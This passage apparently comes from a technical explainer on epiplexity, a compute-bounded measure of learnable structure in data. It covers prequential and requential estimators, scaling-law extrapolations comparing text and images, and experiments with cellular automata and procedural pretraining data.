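Another reason not to rely on Theorem 10 is that the structure it guarantees is part of a random key, which no fast learner could work out from examples without breaking the function. P* is the best program that runs within the time limit, but the definition doesn't limit how long it takes to find that program.

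### Why a time limit on the older measures is not enough

Adding a time limit to sophistication fails because the limit makes the model part nearly constant for every string.

The argument uses another version of sophistication, which agrees with the first up to logarithmic terms. This version is the length of the shortest program p that halts on every input and, given some data d, prints x, with |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c. If p did not have to halt on every input, it could be a short interpreter that runs d as a program. All the structure would then be in d, and p would have the same small length for every string. The halting requirement excludes such an interpreter because it would run forever whenever d is a program that never halts.

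Replacing K(x) with Kᵗ(x) means that only programs that finish within t steps count. An interpreter with a timer can run a program for t steps and print 0 if it has no result by then. This interpreter always halts, so it is an allowed model. It can also run the shortest fast program for any string x, so it qualifies as the model for every x once c is at least its own length. Time-bounded sophistication is then no more than the length of this interpreter, whether x is a novel or a list of hashes.

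Epiplexity avoids the collapse because its programs have to compute probabilities as well as generate strings. An interpreter with a timer could generate strings by running random programs, but to compute the probability of x it would have to add up the contributions of all the programs that print x. Theorem 9 implies that the interpreter can't compute this sum in polynomial time if pseudorandom generators exist, because the resulting probabilities would give each pseudorandom string a code of about k bits.

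V-information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead limits the observer to a family V of models, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The V-entropy of a variable X is the lowest expected surprisal that any model in the family achieves, and V-information is the amount by which V-entropy falls when the model is given a second variable. Like time-bounded entropy, V-entropy measures only what remains unpredictable, not the size of the model that makes the predictions.

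The computational limits in V-entropy also cover only inference, which means making predictions with a finished model. The best model in the family could therefore be one that would take infinite data and computation to produce. Finzi and colleagues see it as an advantage that their approach puts training and inference under a single limit. Their practical estimates clearly do this, because the budget includes the operations spent on training. The formal definition does it only indirectly. A program that trains a network before using it must finish both jobs within T steps, but a program that already contains the finished weights has no training to do. Storing the weights makes the program longer, which the formal definition counts and V-entropy does not. The program in Theorem 10 gets its advantage in the same way, by already containing the key.

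### Dependence on the observer

Epiplexity is defined only for a given time limit. Given time exponential in the size of the board, for example, a short program could find the best chess moves by searching every line of play to the end. AlphaZero needed its large network only because it had far less time.

Learnable structure also depends on what the learner already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) considers a deterministic program that simulates market crises. A risk model given only the simulated prices has to infer the dynamics and may learn a good deal. If it also receives the simulator's source code, the epiplexity of the same prices can fall sharply. Finzi and colleagues define conditional versions of both measures, and suggest that conditioning on an existing model could show which additional data would help it most.

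This dependence is mostly welcome for a trainer with a fixed compute budget, who wants data that suit a particular learner. But it makes small trial runs harder to interpret, because a ranking of datasets at one budget may not hold at another. In one experiment with a cellular automaton, epiplexity rose with the compute budget, then dropped abruptly once the model had enough compute to simulate the rule step by step.

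### Near-ties between programs

Because epiplexity is the length of the single best program, it can jump when two very different programs have almost the same total. The coin that lands heads 900 times in 1,000 flips is an example. Stating its bias takes about 5 bits, and the flips then take about 469. A different program states no bias and estimates it along the way. After h heads in i flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(i + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession. This program encodes the whole sequence in

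log₂ 1,001 + log₂ C(1,000, 900) ≈ 10 + 464 = 474 bits

where C(1,000, 900) is the number of sequences with 900 heads. The total is the same to within a bit, but the model part no longer includes the 5 bits for the bias. Which program wins depends on small details of how long each takes to write down.

Five bits is a small difference, but the same choice exists for neural networks. The Wikipedia compressor by He trains its large network as it goes through the text, so the finished weights never appear in the file. The definition allows programs of this kind, which put nearly all the bits used for learning in the data part. Writing out a trained model gives a shorter total only if it takes fewer bits than the network would waste by learning as it encodes the data. The measurements of Finzi and colleagues suggest that it often does, because their most rigorous way of encoding a trained network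 typically takes several times fewer bits than that waste. Their estimators also avoid the problem by considering only codes that first specify a trained model and then use it to encode the data. The quantity they measure could therefore differ from the one in the formal definition.

Sophistication has a similar problem. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (2013) shows that it can change drastically when the allowance c grows by an amount of order log |x|. Coarse sophistication tries to fix this by letting c vary and adding it to the score as a penalty. It may still be unstable, because slightly changing the penalty's weight can also change the result by a large amount.

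A trainer could instead report a curve of the shortest total for each program length. Kolmogorov proposed something like this in 1974 for an observer with unlimited computing power. A near-tie would appear as a flat stretch, where a much longer program gives almost the same total, making it clear that a single figure for epiplexity was fragile.

### The comparison with MDL

In optimization, the dual of a problem is a second problem derived from the first by a fixed procedure, and its best value bounds the best value of the first. Finzi and colleagues say only that epiplexity "can be viewed as" the dual of MDL, and they prove no such relationship. Their "dual" is an analogy for a change in what is fixed and what varies. Selecting data by epiplexity includes MDL as a step, because it means finding the dataset X whose P* is longest, and finding each P* is an MDL problem with a time limit.

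The analogy also works only for MDL with a two-part code. In such a code, the split between model and data depends on the encoding, a flaw that statisticians can avoid with a one-part code called normalized maximum likelihood. This code uses a whole class of models at once, and its extra length over the best model in the class is the same for every dataset. The extra length measures how flexible the class is, so it cannot rank datasets. Epiplexity needs the two-part code and therefore has the same flaw, although with a universal programming language, the choice of encoding changes the total length by at most a constant if the time limit leaves room for translation.

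In model selection with MDL, a longer model is better only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than the length it adds. A trainer who selects data to maximize epiplexity seeks data that justify the longest possible model. For example, a directory of random ten-digit phone numbers, each listed many times, could justify about 33 bits of model per number, and one could keep adding numbers without limit.

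## Estimating how much a data source teaches

Nobody can search through every program that runs within a time limit, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks and estimate epiplexity as the number of bits needed to describe a trained one. Since the disk space its weights take up is a poor guide to that number, their two estimators describe the training run that produced the weights.

### The area above the final loss

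The prequential estimate needs only an ordinary training run. For each training token, take the model's loss just before it trained on that token, subtract the final model's loss on the same token, and add up the differences:

S ≈ Σ over i of [ log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) ]

Zᵢ is a training token, Pᵢ is the model just before it trains on that token, and P_M is the final model. On a graph of loss against training tokens, S is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

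Suppose one copy of a model trains on 4,000 tokens of random hashes, another on one line repeated many times, and a third on source code. The table shows the average loss, in bits per token, over each block of 1,000 tokens. For simplicity, we take the loss in the last block as the final loss.

| Data | Loss by block | Sum of all losses (bits) | Final loss × 4,000 (bits) | Estimate (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
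| Random hashes | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32,000 | 32,000 | 0 |
| One repeated line | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Source code | 6, 4, 3, 2 | 15,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The four blocks of source code contribute 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 0 bits, for a total of 7,000. The code's lead over the repeated line is modest after 4,000 tokens but grows with more training. If the losses on the next four blocks of code are 1.8, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.4, the estimate for the code rises to 10,100 bits, while the estimate for the repeated line stays at 4,000. The code's estimate rises this much because a lower final loss also increases the contribution of every earlier block.

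The formula comes from prequential coding, the method behind He's Wikipedia compressor, in which the receiver repeats the sender's training steps while decoding. By the end, the receiver has the data and the trained network, so the sum of the losses is the length of a code for both. Subtracting the bits that the final model would need to encode the data should leave the bits that describe the model.

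That subtraction relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the symmetry of information:

K(model) = K(data and model) − K(data given model), up to small terms

Finzi and colleagues call their use of it a heuristic, for two reasons. The measured code lengths are only upper bounds on the two complexities on the right, so their difference can be too high or too low. For example, if the sum of the losses is 3,000 bits too long and the subtracted term is 5,000 bits too long, the estimate is 2,000 bits too low. The theorem also fails for programs with a time limit. A program of the estimated length may exist but take far longer to run than the original training did.

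### Repeated data

The prequential estimate assumes that every token is new to the model when it arrives. A second epoch, or pass through the same data, breaks this assumption. Suppose a model reads the same 1,000 tokens of random hashes four times and gradually memorizes them, with losses of 8, 5, 2 and 0 bits per token. The formula gives 15,000 bits, although the hashes contain only 8,000 bits and none of them would help predict a new hash.

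Finzi and colleagues normally avoid running the final model over the whole training set by measuring its loss on fresh data and multiplying by the number of training tokens. This shortcut would fail here too. For memorized hashes, the loss on fresh data would still be at least 8, so the estimate would be −17,000 bits or lower.

When Su and colleagues compared sources within the Pile, a large text collection, they used only the five largest because the smaller ones would have needed several epochs. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) adapts the estimate to models that train on tasks they generate themselves. It uses the value from the epoch with the lowest combined score for model cost and validation loss. Memorizing the training data does not improve validation loss, so this should stop the count before much memorization occurs,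 though repeated tokens before that point still count.

### A teacher and a student

Much of a prequential code describes details that make no difference to the final model. After a model has learned that a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the code still uses an average of 0.469 bits per flip, because it must specify the exact sequence. Any other long sequence from the same coin would have trained the model about equally well.

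Requential coding exploits this freedom. Finzi and colleagues used it in January 2026, and Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, set out the full method in July. It works as follows:

1. Start two networks, a teacher and a student, from the same random weights.
2. Train the teacher on a batch of real data.
3. Generate a long list of candidate batches from the student, using random numbers from a known seed.
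4. Pick one candidate, by a rule that makes the pick statistically equivalent to a sample from the teacher. Record its position in the list.
5. Train the student on that batch and go back to step 2.

The recorded positions are the code. Anyone who has them, along with the starting weights, the seed and the training procedure, can regenerate the chosen batches and rebuild the student without seeing the teacher or the real data.

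Each position takes about as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher Q and the student P, the extra cost of encoding the teacher's output with the student's probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ over x of Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]

For example, suppose the student gives heads a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 90%. A simple selection rule goes through the student's proposed flips in order, accepts any head, and accepts a tail one time in nine. The accepted flip is then heads 90% of the time. It is usually the first or second on the list, so recording its position takes few bits. The KL divergence is 0.531 bits per flip, and a better rule can get close to that by selecting many flips at once. Once the student also gives heads 90%, the divergence is zero, and further flips take almost no bits to record.

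Qiu and colleagues prove that the expected cost of recording a position is at most KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits. For a batch with a divergence of 10,000 bits, the extra terms add only about 32 bits. The requential estimate is therefore simply the sum of the divergences over all training steps:

S ≈ Σ over t of KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)

Producing the code would be infeasible because the encoder would have to search roughly 2^KL candidates for each batch. Researchers can measure the code's length without this search by drawing each batch directly from the teacher, which has the same statistical effect, and adding up the divergences. Rebuilding the student from a finished code would take about as long as ordinary training, and the definition of epiplexity limits only this running time.

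Qiu and colleagues calculate that the measurement takes about 2.33 times as many operations as ordinary training. Training the teacher and training the student each take one run's worth, and generating the batches adds a third of a run. Finzi and colleagues found that the measurement was typically 2 to 10 times slower than the prequential method, depending on batch size, sequence length and how efficiently the software generates text.

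### How well the two estimates agree

Finzi and colleagues computed both estimates for ten cellular automata (rows of cells that change by a fixed rule), for two kinds of puzzle with hidden information, and for natural data such as text and chess games. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger. The two estimates correlated well, particularly within each group, but they may not always rank two datasets the same way.

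The prequential estimate is larger than the requential one because it approximates requential coding with a teacher that already matches the true distribution of the data. Each step adds the whole gap between the student and the true distribution to the code length, although the student can learn only a little of it at a time. If the teacher instead starts at the student's level and stays slightly ahead, the gap at each step is much smaller, so the code is shorter.

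Finzi and colleagues recommend the prequential estimate for rough rankings, especially when the loss curve of an expensive run is already available, and the requential estimate when accuracy matters more. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither provides a per-batch signal that takes little compute and that training could optimize directly, so methods that use epiplexity during training need online approximations.

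The absolute figures will probably fall as coding methods improve. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code by averaging the teacher's weights over recent steps, and by occasionally resetting the teacher to the student's weights and retraining it to its previous loss. For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code took around 1 bit per parameter, while the best standard methods for compressing finished weights need up to 4. Qiu and colleagues expect a better choice of teachers to shorten the code substantially further.

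Even a perfect choice of teachers would leave some excess in the requential code length, because the code never gets shorter when the student forgets something, so it includes structure that the student learned early in training and later lost. The requential code length is still a true upper bound on the length of the student's shortest description, unlike the prequential estimate. But the requential code length is not an upper bound on epiplexity, because the best program within the budget might be a different and longer one.

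### Choosing the model size and the amount of training

Describing one trained network is only part of the job, because epiplexity is the length of the model in the shortest two-part code. Finding that code requires a search over networks. By the rule of thumb introduced earlier, training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations and using it to encode a dataset of 𝒟 tokens takes about 2N𝒟, so with a budget of T operations

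6ND + 2N𝒟 ≤ T

Among the networks that satisfy this limit, the best is the one with the smallest value of

bits to describe the model + 𝒟 × loss per token

The first term for that network is the estimate of epiplexity, and the second is the estimate of time-bounded entropy.

Suppose the budget is 6 × 10¹⁸ operations and the dataset has 5 billion tokens. Training on all of it allows a model with 150 million parameters, while training on half allows 240 million. The larger model learns more from each token but trains on fewer, and only experiments can show which model gives the shorter total.

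Finzi and colleagues tuned the learning rate on a small network and used a standard rule to transfer it to larger ones. They then trained networks of many widths and depths, and plotted the total code length of each against the number of operations used so far. The lowest points across all the runs approximate the shortest possible code at each budget of operations. This lower edge is jagged when the number of runs is limited, so they smoothed it and kept only one point from each run.

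With unlimited compute and the prequential estimate, the total of the model and data parts is shortest when the number of training tokens, D, equals the number of tokens to encode, 𝒟. If more training lowers the final loss by a small amount x, the data part shrinks by 𝒟x bits. The model part grows by about Dx bits, because it is the area between the loss curve and the final loss across all D training tokens. More training therefore shortens the total only until D reaches 𝒟.

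### Extrapolating with scaling laws

A direct measurement for a trillion tokens would require an enormous training run. Finzi and colleagues instead used published scaling laws that predict the loss from both the model size and the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited training data. The other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite training, and N₀, D₀, α and β are fitted numbers.

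With unlimited computing, the model can be as large as necessary and the middle term disappears. After u training tokens, the loss is E + (D₀/u)^β. The area above the final loss is therefore

S = ∫ from 0 to D of [ (D₀/u)^β − (D₀/D)^β ] du

The first part of the integral is D₀^β · D^(1−β)/(1−β) and the second is D₀^β · D^(1−β). Subtracting them and setting D = 𝒟 gives

S = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · 𝒟^(1−β)

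For a trillion tokens of language, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 × 10⁹, so S ≈ 0.399 × 411 × 3.80 × 10⁸ ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁰ nats, or about 11 gigabytes. For a trillion tokens of 32×32-pixel images, β is 0.399 and D₀ is 1.95 × 10⁶, so S ≈ 0.664 × 323 × 1.63 × 10⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁹ nats. By this estimate, the language data has about 18 times as much learnable structure as the image data.

The table shows the formula's result for each scaling law that Finzi and colleagues used. The language law comes from the 2022 study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model. The others come from a 2020 study by Tom Henighan and colleagues, adjusted to count parameters the same way.

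| Data (10¹² tokens) | β | D₀ | Epiplexity with unlimited computing (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | 0.285 | 1.49 × 10⁹ | 6.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Images, 32×32 codes | 0.560 | 1.63 × 10⁸ | 9.6 × 10⁹ |
| Images, 16×16 codes | 0.441 | 4.44 × 10⁷ | 9.5 × 10⁹ |
| Video, 16×16×16 codes | 0.718 | 1.79 × 10⁸ | 5.2 × 10⁹ |
| Images, 32×32 pixels | 0.399 | 1.95 × 10⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| Images, 16×16 pixels | 0.820 | 8.94 × 10⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁹ |
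| Images, 8×8 pixels | 0.566 | 2.66 × 10⁶ | 9.1 × 10⁸ |

Finzi and colleagues make their comparison at a budget of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the amount used to train Meta's Llama 3 70B. At that budget, the figures for language and for 32×32 pixels are both slightly more than 10% below the limits in the table.

The "codes" come from vector quantization (VQ), in which a separate network replaces each patch of an image with an entry from a learned codebook. For 32×32 grids, predicting codes instead of pixels raises the estimate from 3.5 to 9.6 billion nats. Finzi and colleagues suggest that the codes let the model focus on higher-level features. Another possible reason is that each code represents a whole patch, so a trillion codes cover far more image than a trillion pixel values. Video has less structure than still images at the same resolution, probably because successive frames are similar.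 It also has less randomness, with an E of 1.15 nats per token compared with 4.23 for images in 16×16 codes.

Language has by far the most structure of the data sources in the table, but nearly all of its information is still unpredictable. The same scaling law gives a time-bounded entropy of about 1.8 × 10¹² nats for the trillion tokens, so epiplexity makes up about 3% of the total. For 32×32 pixels, its share is about 0.15%.

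Rankings by this formula depend on the amount of data, 𝒟. At 100 billion tokens, the 32×32 image codes have about a third more epiplexity than the 16×16 codes. The two are almost equal at a trillion tokens, and at 10 trillion the 16×16 codes have about a third more, because their smaller β makes epiplexity grow faster with 𝒟.

Part of the 18-fold gap may also reflect how much material goes into each token. A text token usually covers several characters, while a pixel token records a single brightness or colour value.

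### Direct measurements of text, chess and images

A smaller experiment avoids some of this difficulty by using text one character at a time. Finzi and colleagues compared three datasets:

- OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 96 characters
- games from the chess site Lichess, also split into characters
- CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, which they converted to greyscale and read pixel by pixel, row by row

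They trained models with 1 million to 160 million parameters on at most 5 billion tokens, and used the requential estimate with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. One caption puts the data to be encoded at 1 billion tokens, but the main text and experimental details both give 5 billion. The larger figure fits the budget better, because setting D and 𝒟 both to 5 billion allows 150 million parameters, close to the largest model they trained, while setting both to 1 billion would allow 750 million.

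The web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. CIFAR-5M, the image dataset, had the most total information, but more than 99% of it was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel. Structure was only a tiny fraction of the total in all three datasets.

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar comparison and added two artificial datasets, one of uniformly random strings and one of trivially repeating strings. Each dataset had 5 billion tokens, and the models trained on each token once. The requential code was short for both artificial datasets, much longer for images, and longest for text. The full prequential code, without the subtraction, gave similar figures for random strings, images and text because it also includes the noise. Compressing the finished weights was no better, since the result mainly reflected the size of the model.

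These measurements are good evidence that the estimator separates structure from noise, because the right answer for the two artificial datasets is known in advance. It isn't known for text and images, where the result also depends on how well the learner suits the data. Finzi and colleagues use the gap between text and images to help explain why pretraining on text is so widely useful, but that is a further claim about transfer.

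### Earlier measures of the same area

Several older measures also add up how far a loss exceeds some floor. Physicists introduced excess entropy in the 1980s, under various names, for stationary processes, whose statistics do not change over time. As an observer sees more of the preceding symbols, the next symbol becomes easier to predict, until its uncertainty settles at a constant rate. Excess entropy adds up the uncertainty above that rate across all symbols. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 from a random start has an excess entropy of 1 bit, because the first symbol has 1 bit of uncertainty and the rest have none.

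This curve looks much like a training curve, but excess entropy, like sophistication, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

Information transfer, which Xiao Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, is closer in purpose to epiplexity. It measures how much a classifier learns from its training data by adding up a version of the loss difference adapted to held-out examples. Finzi and colleagues took the subtraction in their prequential estimate partly from this work. Epiplexity adds the compute budget and the search for the best model within it.

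Surplus description length, introduced by William Whitney and colleagues in 2020, is nearly the same quantity but is used for the opposite purpose. It subtracts either the entropy of the data or a fixed target loss from each loss during training, then adds up the differences. With losses of 6, 4, 3 and 2 and a target of 2, the result is 7,000 bits, the same as the prequential estimate. With a target of 1, it is 11,000. Whitney and colleagues used it to compare ways of representing the inputs to a task, and preferred representations with a smaller surplus because a model could learn the task from them more efficiently.

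### When a large area means a poor learner

A large area can be a sign of inefficient learning, so it may seem odd to treat it as a merit of the data. Suppose a badly tuned model trains on the source code from the first example and has losses of 6, 6, 5 and 2. It ends at the same loss as before, but the estimate rises from 7,000 bits to 11,000 because the model learned more slowly. Poor tuning can also lower the estimate. If the losses stay at 6 throughout, the model has learned nothing and the estimate is zero.

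Searching for the model with the shortest total code length avoids much of this problem. Encoding another 4,000 tokens at a loss of 2 takes 8,000 bits, which brings the total to 15,000 bits for the well-tuned model and 19,000 for the slow one. The search rejects the slow model, so its inflated area doesn't affect the estimate. But if every candidate learns slowly, even the best of them will give an inflated estimate.

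Qiu and colleagues show that the estimate can depend on the learner. They trained networks of very different sizes on the same data and measured how many bits each needed to reach a given loss. Larger networks needed fewer bits, even with about 100 times as many parameters, because they learn more from each token. Averaging the predictions of up to eight networks also reduced the number of bits. Larger networks use more computing too, which Qiu and colleagues think explains part of the effect. A high estimate from a small model could therefore mean either that the data have a lot of structure or that the model learns it inefficiently.

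The scaling-law formula has the same ambiguity. For large datasets, a smaller β means both a slower fall in loss and a higher epiplexity, but the formula doesn't show whether the data or the architecture is responsible. Finzi and colleagues say that these exponents depend only weakly on the architecture in large-scale training. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) mostly supports this, with one clear exception. It separates the noise in an image classification task from the error that training can remove, and fits an exponent to the removable error for five architectures. Four of the exponents lie between 0.030 and 0.039. MobileNetV3's is 0.135, although the noise is about 0.10 nats for all five architectures.

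The comparison of text and images may depend on the choice of architecture. All the models were transformers, which were originally developed for language, and they processed each image as a single line of 1,024 pixels. Vertically adjacent pixels were 32 places apart, and the models could process only 512 tokens at a time, or half an image. An architecture built for images might learn structure that these models missed, which would raise the estimate for images, or describe the same structure in fewer bits, which would lower it.

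The estimate's dependence on architecture may not matter to a trainer who has already chosen a transformer. Finzi and colleagues note that one could restrict the definition to models that a particular architecture and training procedure can reach. Poor tuning is a more serious problem, because the trainer could fix it and doing so might change the ranking of data sources.

Finzi and colleagues list the fixed architecture, imperfect tuning and the smoothing of the search results as the main sources of error. They believe these errors are unlikely to reverse the order of two datasets when the gap is already large or part of a clear trend. That is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the comparisons with a different architecture. Research on related measures gives some reason for caution. *Position* (2025) finds that small changes to training can drastically alter many of the measures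 meant to predict, from a trained network, how well it will handle new examples, while barely affecting the network's performance.

An error of this kind could be large without reversing the 18-fold gap between text and pixels, but even a small one could reverse the 1% gap between the two kinds of image code. A trainer choosing between similar sources of web text is more likely to face small gaps. Before relying on one, they should at least retune the learning rate separately for each source and check that the order stays the same.

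## Generating training data with simple programs

A few lines of code can generate as much training data as needed. It is less clear that a model can learn anything useful from this data, because a basic theorem of information theory seems to rule it out.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose W is whatever a trainer wants a model to know about, and X is natural data collected from it. The trainer then turns X into synthetic data Y without going back to W. By the data processing inequality,

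I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of the other. Processing can lose information about W but cannot add any. Kolmogorov complexity follows the matching rule mentioned earlier,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

because one way to print f(x) is to print x and then run f on it. A billion tokens from a short program therefore contain hardly more information than the program and its input.

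Sampling from a language model doesn't avoid this problem. Finzi and colleagues point out that sampling software picks tokens with a pseudorandom number generator, so the synthetic text is a deterministic function of the model, the prompt and the seed. Yet synthetic data often helps. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) raises the same objection, but finds that a model pretrained on the output of random computations learns faster when later trained on real data.

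As with AlphaZero, both inequalities are correct but describe observers with unlimited computing power. For example, a large number N determines the list of its prime factors, so the list has zero entropy given N. An observer with unlimited computing power would gain nothing from the list, but a learner that cannot factor N would gain a great deal. Whoever computed the list created no information in Shannon's sense, but did work that the learner could not do.

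### Theorem 12: a short program can create noise

Finzi and colleagues prove that time-bounded entropy, unlike Shannon entropy, can rise enormously under a deterministic function. If a pseudorandom generator G stretches a random k-bit seed into n bits, with advantage at most ε(k), then

H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε(k) − c

The increase in time-bounded entropy is at least the lower bound in Theorem 9 minus the entropy of the seed, which is at most k plus a constant. For a 256-bit seed and a million bits of output, the increase is about 999,700 bits.

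Nearly all of that increase is noise, because the output has almost no epiplexity. Theorem 12 proves that computation can create something new for a bounded observer, but not that it can create structure.

The theory does give one practical hint. Suppose a reversible transformation g has a short, fast inverse, like replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet. A learner can undo the transformation and then use its best code for the original data, so

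MDL_T′(g(X)) ≤ MDL_T(X) + |g⁻¹| + c

where MDL_T is the sum of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, |g⁻¹| is the length of the program for the inverse, and T′ is T plus the time it takes to run. The letter substitution can add only the few bits needed to describe it. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise trainers who want to create interesting information to avoid functions with simple, fast inverses. This is not enough by itself, since a pseudorandom generator follows the advice perfectly.

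### Three rules for a row of cells

Elementary cellular automata are about the simplest programs that can produce complicated data. Each one is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

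| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New centre cell, rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New centre cell, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre cell, rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A rule's name is its eight outputs read as a binary number, so the rule with outputs 00011110 is rule 30. Under rule 30, a single 1 surrounded by 0s becomes 111 after one step and 11001 after two.

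Stephen Wolfram sorted the rules into four classes by what they do to a random starting row. Class I rules settle into a uniform row, class II rules form simple repeating patterns, class III rules look chaotic, and class IV rules produce complex structures.

Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps from a random starting row. The dataset for each rule had 100 million tokens. They measured epiplexity and time-bounded entropy conditional on the starting row, so the randomness of that row did not count toward either measure.

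| Rule | Class | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | II | quickly reaches its minimum | low | low |
| 30 | III | does not improve | close to the maximum | almost none |
| 54 | IV | falls slowly and keeps falling | medium | high |

The classical measures do not distinguish these datasets. The starting row determines the final row, so the conditional Shannon entropy is zero for all three rules, and the programs that generate the data differ only in the eight bits that specify the rule.

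Rule 15 is easy because each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, and if the ends of the row are joined, the result is the starting row moved 48 places to the right. The models could not find such a shortcut for rule 30. With rule 54, a model can predict part of the result from larger patterns in the row without working through every step.

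The result for rule 30 applies to 48 steps and to learners of this kind. In another of their experiments, a model learned to run the rule forwards for eight steps, but not backwards. A trainer could therefore use the same eight-bit rule to generate either learnable data or noise by changing the number of steps.

### Do complex rules help with other tasks?

A model that has learned a lot of structure from rule 54 may not be any better at other tasks. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, had already tested whether training on cellular automata helps with unrelated tasks. They trained a separate copy of GPT-2, an early language model, on each of many rules. Each copy took windows of 60 steps and 100 cells as input and predicted the row either one or five steps ahead.

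They then froze the trained layers and fitted only new input and output layers to each of four tasks:

- an easy puzzle, in which squares on a grid change colour in a fixed order
- a harder one, in which shapes change colour, rotate and move at once
- predicting moves in strong players' chess games
- finding the best move in Nim, a game of taking objects from heaps

Freezing stops the model from relearning everything on the new task. For the puzzles and Nim, they scored each model by how quickly it reached a set accuracy, and for chess they used its final accuracy. They compared these scores with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of each rule's output, a count of distinct substrings that is closely related to compressibility. The correlations were 0.73 for the easy puzzle, 0.39 for the hard one, 0.44 for chess and 0.63 for Nim. Class I and II rules generally gave the worst results, and class IV rules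 did best on chess. Models learned the easy puzzle more slowly when the rows were shuffled, so the models had learned something from how the rows changed over time.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance peaks at a "sweet spot" between order and chaos. The evidence that performance rises as rules move away from order is much better than the evidence that it falls as they approach chaos. The evidence for the fall is that certain chaotic rules, such as 105, 146 and 150, did poorly on the harder puzzle and chess. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these rules may be too random to predict. But rule 150 sets a cell to 1 when an odd number of cells among it and its two neighbors are 1. A model that sees the current row could predict the next one perfectly, so randomness can't be the whole explanation, at least for predictions one step ahead.

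Every elementary rule has this trivial one-step solution. But models trained on the more complex rules attended more to earlier rows, even though they didn't need them. Models that predicted one step ahead also did better on the later tasks than models that predicted five steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the unnecessarily elaborate solutions are what transferred. If so, we can't reliably infer what a network learns from data by looking at the shortest program that generates it.

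### Warming up a language model

Researchers often call data generated by an explicit algorithm "procedural data" to distinguish it from text written by another model. They mostly use it as a brief warm-up before ordinary pretraining.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, tried several sources, including balanced brackets, sorting, copying, cellular automaton rule 110 and a task called Set, in which the model repeats a sequence with the duplicates removed. They first tested very small models on retrieval, showing them 30 pairs of symbols and then asking for the partner of one symbol. A warm-up on brackets raised accuracy from about 10% to 98%. Rule 110 did little for retrieval but raised accuracy on one form of addition from 76% to 91%. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the sequences from the best source for each task, even though shuffling did not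 change how often each symbol appeared.

After a warm-up on 2.1 million tokens of procedural data, a model reached the usual loss on web text with 55% of the usual amount of real data. For code it needed 67%, and for school-style mathematics 86%, with a somewhat longer warm-up. More procedural data did not reliably help, which makes sense if a model soon learns all it can from a simple rule.

A generator with more variety might stay useful for longer. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a 12-by-12 grid of cells, each with ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights as the rule. Each sequence uses a new network, so the model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids. A warm-up on 164 million such tokens lowered perplexity by 4–6% in models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, and it beat a warm-up on 1.6 billion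 tokens of ordinary text. The gains on reasoning tests were smaller. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 36.6% to 37.9% when the model had 32 attempts at each, and the gain on HumanEval, a programming test, was not statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues also sorted the sequences by how much gzip could compress them. The best warm-up data compressed to more than 50% of its original size for web text and to 30–40% for code. These ranges were roughly similar to the ratios for the real data, which were 60–70% for web text and 32% for code. Ranking the generators on a single scale of complexity would therefore give the wrong answer for at least one of the two.

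Most of this work used fairly small models and little data. *Logic Before Language* (2026), which uses formal logic for the warm-up, makes the same observation. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and up to 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. The table shows how much each warm-up changed the 3-billion-parameter models' average score on ten benchmarks, averaged over four training corpora.

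| Warm-up | Change in score (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Interleaved brackets | +1.3 |
| Neural cellular automata | +1.2 |
| Brackets with extra markers | +0.9 |
| Ordinary text | +0.2 |
| Set (removing duplicates) | −7.2 |

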